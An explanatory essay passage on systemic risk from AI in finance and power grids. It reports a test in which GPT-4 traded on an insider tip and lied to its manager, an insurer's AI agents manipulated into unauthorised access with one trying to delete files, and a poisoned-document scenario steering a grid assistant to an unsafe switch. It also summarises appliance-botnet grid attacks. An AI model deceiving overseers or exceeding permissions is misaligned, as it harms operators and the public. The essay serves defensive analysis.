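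Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve gave language models a task that economists had earlier given to people. Players take turns deciding whether to buy or sell an asset. Each has a private clue about its value and can see what earlier players did. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. The researchers could get them to follow the crowd when that was profitable by telling them to maximise profit.

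This is reassuring only if the clues differ. If 50 funds use the same model to read the same news, they may all sell even if each ignores the crowd. The simulated prediction market described earlier, in which ten copies of one model did no better than one, is closer to that situation.

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 tested six language models with real money, giving each $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. All six had the same instructions and market data. When the contest ended in early November, one was up by about 22% and another was down by more than 60%. The models clearly didn't all make the same trades, but we can't infer from six small accounts over less than three weeks what hundreds of funds would do in a panic.

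The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* examined funds that already used AI. AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. The IMF also saw signs that some of the AI-driven funds traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, possibly as part of a rush to sell. These funds were a small part of the market, and trading faster doesn't mean that they sell at the same time.

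### Prices that rise without an agreement

Firms that agree to keep prices high are breaking competition law in most countries. Learning programs may reach the same result without any agreement.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, recorded the profit and gradually chose the most profitable ones more often. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a cartel would have made compared with competing firms. For example, if competing firms would make £100 a day and a cartel £200, the programs would have made £170 to £190.

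The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The second program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices went back up, so undercutting was unprofitable.

The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn this, and a real market would change long before then. Language models don't start from nothing. In work first published in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pairs of language models settled on prices well above the competitive level in simulations of 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

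Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated trading by learning programs that had private information about an asset. The programs came to trade on it less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits. Some learned to punish rivals that traded aggressively. Others had lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck and stopped trying them. A regulator looking for signs of punishment would miss the second group.

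The best market evidence comes from petrol retailing rather than finance. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German filling stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby. Where just two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so they couldn't examine how it set prices.

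People can also coordinate prices without AI. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. The evidence in that case included recorded phone calls and other signs of human intent, which an investigator might not find if two learning programs coordinated prices.

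### Reconstructing a decision

The SEC could trace Knight's loss to one server and a counting step that a programmer had moved seven years earlier. A supervisor investigating a learned model's trade would first need the exact inputs, settings and model version. If the firm rents the model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The FSB adds that the firm may not have access to a supplier's training data, and that some models keep changing while in use.

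A perfect replay confirms what the model did but not why, and asking the model for its reasons may not help. In 2023 Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulation and gave it an insider tip that it was not supposed to use. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of runs and usually gave its manager a false reason afterwards. It is now an old model, but in this test its explanations could not replace the log of what it had read before trading.

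### The same credit score at every lender

Lenders shared scoring models long before they used AI. Most large American lenders use scores from the company FICO, which are based on files held by three credit bureaus. Someone with an inaccurate score may therefore get the same answer from every lender.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay and wrongly accept 10% of those who would not. The results depend on whether their mistakes are related:

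| | Five lenders with unrelated errors | Five lenders with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| A good applicant is refused by all five | 0.001% | 10% |
| A bad applicant is accepted by at least one | 41% | 10% |

The shared score is much worse for the good applicant but protects lenders from people who apply everywhere until someone says yes. Real lenders fall somewhere in between. Lending also differs from the earlier hiring example because the number of loans isn't fixed. When every firm misjudges a job applicant, someone else gets the job, but a loan that every lender wrongly refuses may never be made.

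Errors in the files can follow people in the same way. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 Americans, about one in five got a bureau to correct an error they had disputed on at least one of their three credit reports. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

Credit scores can also be less accurate for whole groups. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their files contained less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval. A more powerful model trained on the same limited files could not equalise precision, but new data might. The FSB says data such as payment behaviour and cash flow can help lenders assess people whom older methods serve badly.

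These studies don't show how often every lender turns down the same good applicant. Public American mortgage data don't identify applicants, so researchers can't follow someone from one lender to the next. A lender also rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

The FSB's examples of AI in lending need similar care. One bank used machine learning to warn of trouble at small businesses, and caught more than 95% of bad loans at least three months early. More than 80% of the businesses it flagged avoided default. These figures alone don't show that the model worked well, because a model that flagged every borrower would catch all the bad loans, and most of those borrowers would avoid default anyway. Judging the model also requires knowing how many healthy businesses it flagged and what happened to similar businesses that got no help.

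Another bank's language model cut the time to draft a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It was over 80% accurate at extracting financial data. At 80% accuracy, a proposal with 30 extracted figures would contain about six errors, so the time saved depends on how long a person spends checking the figures.

Shared models can threaten lenders as well as applicants. Before 2008, investors around the world relied on a few rating agencies to assess bonds built from slices of mortgage debt. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that Standard & Poor's gave top-rated bonds of this kind a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% defaulted. The agencies, using models that people had written by hand, badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

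### What supervisors worry about

In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* report, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, but it did not report a case of this.

Its more immediate concern was suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms already used AI, and outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses. The three most commonly named model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73%. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

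European Central Bank research published on 18 November 2026 reached a similar conclusion about reliance on a few AI providers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports that institutions could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks. For example, if one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses it to summarise loan applications, they are unlikely to make the same bad decisions, but an outage at the supplier would stop both tasks.

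An attack could do the same. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

In October, the FSB published its final list of 12 recommended practices, which are voluntary and include human oversight and managing dependence on AI suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the FSB's cases, in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

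Supervisors may also be missing problems. *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the FSB called its members' monitoring "early stage" and said that market correlations and dependence on suppliers were especially hard to track. The lack of evidence that AI traders make correlated trades is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Limits, halts and capital

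Many existing controls work without anyone understanding the program behind an order. A size limit can block an order that is too large, whether a person, an old function or a language model sent it.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows how much hard limits can help. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices briefly fell. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The limits worked far better than the warnings, though they were still much too loose.

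Trading halts are the equivalent for a whole market. JD Supra sets out the American rules, under which a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3.25 pm stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time, though nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

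On the first of those days, 9 March, the halt took 4 minutes 13 seconds to start. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* explains that the official index still used the previous day's closing price for any share that had not yet traded. With up-to-date prices, trading would have stopped one second after the opening, so old data can delay even a fast control.

A halt also has to last long enough. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought CME's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. Outside US trading hours, CME now pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

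Badly designed halts can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, and it shut early on two of the first four days. The authorities then dropped the system. Pauses in individual American shares have had mixed results. On Nasdaq they helped traders settle on a price, but volatility was higher afterwards.

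Capital rules limit the remaining damage by requiring banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board concluded that stronger capital had helped large banks absorb the shock of the pandemic instead of spreading it, although governments and central banks also gave enormous support. Capital can absorb a loss whether or not anyone can explain the model that caused it. But a bank may hold too little capital if it estimates its likely losses with the same mistaken model as other banks.

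The evidence for model-risk rules is weaker. In 2011 American bank regulators told banks to keep a list of their models and have independent staff test them. A year later, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made from its London office. The bank later found that a new risk model relied on staff copying figures into spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The error made the trades look less risky than they were, and the bank's reviewers had approved the model. It's harder to count the bad models that such reviews have stopped, because those never cause a public loss.

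None of these measures keeps a bank running when its AI supplier fails. The EU now lets financial supervisors inspect technology suppliers that they consider critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, mainly in cloud computing, data and IT services. None was mainly a developer of AI models. A bank's assessor should therefore check which cloud provider each AI supplier uses, since suppliers that share one could fail together. The bank can then switch off an AI service for a day to see whether staff can still process loans and stop fraud.

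## Worked case: electricity grids

Suppose three power lines run side by side to a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts (MW), and together they carry 180, or 60 each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limit. If a second fails before anyone reduces the load, all 180 MW moves to the last line, and protective equipment switches it off.

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. After one loss, they must adjust the grid so that it could survive another. They can do this only if they know about the first loss.

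Supply also has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, automatic equipment cuts off some customers first, a step called load shedding.

### The blackout of August 2003

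On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. The sequence of events below comes mainly from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

Monitoring failed first. MISO, a regional organisation that oversaw the network of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, used a program to estimate the state of the grid so that staff could test what another failure would do. At about 12.15 pm the program gave a bad result because its data wrongly showed one line as working. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, then went to lunch. An outdated status for another line later caused more trouble, and the program was not fully working again until 4.04 pm.

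Shortly after 2.14 pm, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. Engineers later traced the fault to a timing error in the program. At 2.41 the main server failed, and the system moved the stalled alarm program to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server by 3.08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. They were not, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

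FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too tall under its lines. At 3.05 a main line touched a tree and switched off while carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree and switched off at 3.32, and a third at 3.41. Each failure left more power for the remaining lines to carry.

AEP, a neighbouring utility, rang at 2.32 to say that a line between the two networks had briefly switched off. A nuclear plant and MISO rang later about other signs of trouble. FirstEnergy's operators discounted the warnings because they conflicted with their own, outdated information. Yet FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting correct readings and sending them to MISO and AEP.

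By about 3.46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody tried this, and the Task Force thought it might already have been too late. At 4.06 a fourth main line failed. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault, then responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and switched off undamaged lines. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout stopped spreading where the disturbance had weakened with distance, or where stronger networks absorbed it.

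The operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the fourth line's failure. In the Task Force's view, no person could have stopped the cascade after that.

### Botnets of air conditioners

An attacker might also disrupt a grid without breaking into a utility. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated a Mirai-style botnet of air conditioners and water heaters, which the attacker switches on all at once. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the attack on a much larger grid model that included more of a real grid's protective equipment.

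| Simulation | Sudden extra demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, small model of the western US grid | 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Polish grid in summer 2008 | 1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unserved |
| Huang and colleagues, North American regional grid | 1% | 822,000 | No extra line overloads and nobody loses power |
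| Same grid | 10% | 8.2 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand |
| Same grid | 30% | 24 million | Load shedding cuts up to 25%, but no total blackout |

The first row looks alarming mainly because the model was small. At one kilowatt each, 90,000 air conditioners use 90 MW, so the model's total demand was only about 300 MW. The Polish result is harder to dismiss, but Huang and colleagues argue that the modelled grid can't have met the N-1 rule. Texas, for example, keeps about 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, far more than the 700 MW or so that a 1% rise in peak demand would add. The earlier study also disconnected lines as soon as they were overloaded, whereas real equipment can carry a mild overload for a while.

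I think the later study is more convincing about attacks spread evenly across a grid. But *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) found that an attacker does considerably better by choosing a few neighbouring places where the voltage is already close to unstable. The attacker would need a map of the network, but could estimate its current weak points partly from data that grid operators publish for electricity traders.

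A smaller sudden change in demand can disrupt a smaller grid. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, used a public model of Great Britain's grid with about 40,000 MW of demand. Without batteries, a sudden increase of 1,027 MW near London was enough to trigger load shedding. About 147,000 home car chargers would draw that much power at 7 kW each. Adding 500 MW of fast-acting batteries raised the threshold to 1,541 MW.

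A real event suggests that these thresholds are at least plausible. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost about 1,900 MW of generation within minutes of a lightning strike. Load shedding cut power to roughly 1.1 million customers for up to 45 minutes. The railways took much longer to recover. About 60 trains shut themselves down when the frequency dipped, although the wires above them were still live, and roughly half had to wait for a technician to restart them. Someone assessing only the grid would have missed this problem, because the fault was in how the trains responded.

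Protection against appliance attacks need not be expensive. In a 2019 follow-up study using a small model of the New England grid, Soltan and colleagues found generator settings that would prevent line overloads even if an attacker changed demand by 8%. These settings raised operating costs by 2% to 6%. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at a US energy laboratory thought such attacks were unlikely but possibly a growing risk.

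### What AI does in control rooms

Most public evidence about AI on grids concerns pilots and advisory tools. California's grid operator, CAISO, has tried generative AI on outage requests, which companies submit before taking a line or power station out of service. Staff have to read each request, look up past data and calculate the effect on the grid. A tool called Genie, built by the software company OATI, is meant to speed up and simplify this work, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. CAISO hoped to have it in its outage software by December 2025 if it saved time without reducing reliability, according to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel on field experience with such tools, in which CAISO took part.

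Researchers at NLR, a US national energy laboratory, are developing eGridGPT, an assistant that combines language models with a simulation of the grid to give operators recommendations (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). One intended use is sorting through as many as 1,000 alarms an hour. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool from the same project that runs on the control room's own computers.

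In these accounts, AI helps staff handle information and make decisions. None describes AI opening or closing switches on its own. Ordinary relays have far more autonomy, since they can disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second without human approval. Assessors should still check each product's permissions, because suppliers are adding AI to the software that monitors and controls grids. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an effort to track these additions.

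An advisory tool can also do harm. If an alarm tool hides the one alarm that matters, operators will be left without a warning, as FirstEnergy's were in 2003 when their alarm software failed.

### From a false document to a switch

*SoK*, a 2026 paper by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviews research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. It divides the risk into five parts and illustrates them with an imaginary grid assistant. The last column below applies the same five parts to Ohio.

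| Part | What it covers | The imaginary assistant | Ohio in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities of attackers and defenders | AI helps an attacker target the utility | No attacker |
| Infiltration pathways | How bad data or software gets in | Attacker alters something the assistant reads | Outdated line data disrupted MISO's program |
| Cross-system propagation | How the failure spreads | Neighbouring lines take more load, and other tools reuse the false information | Power shifted from line to line |
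| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome | Operator approves, but relies on the assistant | Operators were in charge but couldn't see the network |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover | Utility and supplier are unsure who should act | IT staff didn't check the alarms with operators |

In the scenario, a utility buys an assistant that reads engineering manuals, fault reports and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. An operator short of time accepts it.

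Suppose one of the three lines to the city is out for repair, but the attacker has changed a note to say that it is back in service. The assistant recommends switching off a second line for maintenance, since two lines are enough to supply the city. The operator checks the recommendation against the written procedure, finds that it complies and opens the switch. The last line then has to carry all 180 MW and disconnects, and the power that was passing through the city to other areas moves to a neighbouring utility's lines. The false note has also been copied into a maintenance program and a repair crew's schedule, so staff trying to restore power have the wrong information about the first line.

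Thapa and colleagues present this case as an illustration, not a real incident. Its separate steps are realistic, since prompt injection and automation bias are well documented and overloads do spread from line to line. But there is little evidence about the whole chain. Of the sources in the review, 157 dealt with new capabilities and only 23 with spread between systems, and the researchers call the evidence on spread sparse.

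Most of the framework also fits the 2003 blackout, which happened long before language models, so much of this risk isn't new. The biggest difference may be how a failure spreads. The 2003 disturbance weakened with distance, but a faulty update to a shared model could affect utilities on different continents equally, even though no power line connects them. They would have outages together only if they used the faulty advice at about the same time.

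### Guidance from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US cyber security agency, CISA, published the American edition, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

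The guidance has four principles, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025): owners should understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in safeguards and human oversight. CISA and its partners also want owners to keep monitoring how the AI performs. ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, gives two examples of what could go wrong: a model of an industrial process may drift, or AI may lead someone to bypass a safety procedure.

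This is sensible advice, but control room operators need more detail. Thapa and colleagues complain that high-level principles in this field often don't specify what operators should log, when to escalate a problem or how to switch to a fallback while the system keeps running. For the imaginary assistant, "human oversight" would have to become an instruction such as "before opening a switch, confirm the state of the parallel lines from live readings".

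### Limiting the spread

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means limiting what an AI system can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. The grid assistant could draft a switching order but have no means of sending it. A conventional program could then reject any order that would overload a line or leave the grid unable to survive another failure. Engineers have had the necessary calculations for decades, though MISO's experience shows that the program must be running and have current data.

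Limiting what a remote service can make a device do is useful for appliances too. Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their rate. If an attacker took over a service that schedules 147,000 chargers and switched them all on, the delay would make demand rise by about 1.7 MW a second instead of by more than 1,000 MW at once. The delay would not help if the attacker replaced the chargers' software.

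Separating the office and control networks makes it harder to get from an office computer to a switch on the grid. In December 2015 attackers got into three Ukrainian electricity companies through their office networks, stole passwords for remote access to the control systems, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An AI assistant that reads email and documents should therefore stay outside the control network and work from a one-way copy of its data. This separation can't keep out a false document that the assistant is supposed to read, and it doesn't prevent appliance attacks, which act on the grid through ordinary demand for power.

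The Ukrainian companies restored power within about six hours because their staff could drive to substations and work the switches by hand. A utility that replaces such switches or stops training people to use them loses this fallback. FirstEnergy's backup server did not help because it received the same stalled program as the first. A useful backup for an AI assistant would therefore be a printed procedure or an older program rather than another copy of the model.

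Staff also have to know when to use the fallback. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure. A separate device could have sent it a test signal every minute and sounded a buzzer if no alarm appeared. For an AI alarm tool, the test should simulate a realistic fault, because the tool may hide an alarm that staff need even when it is running normally.

Finally, operators need a second source of information that doesn't depend on the first. Two assistants that read the same altered note will probably agree, so the operator should check the switch's own sensor or ring someone at the substation. FirstEnergy's operators had a second source in the people who kept telephoning them, but the operators trusted their screens. A control room also needs a rule for when two sources disagree, such as stopping all planned switching until someone finds out which is right.
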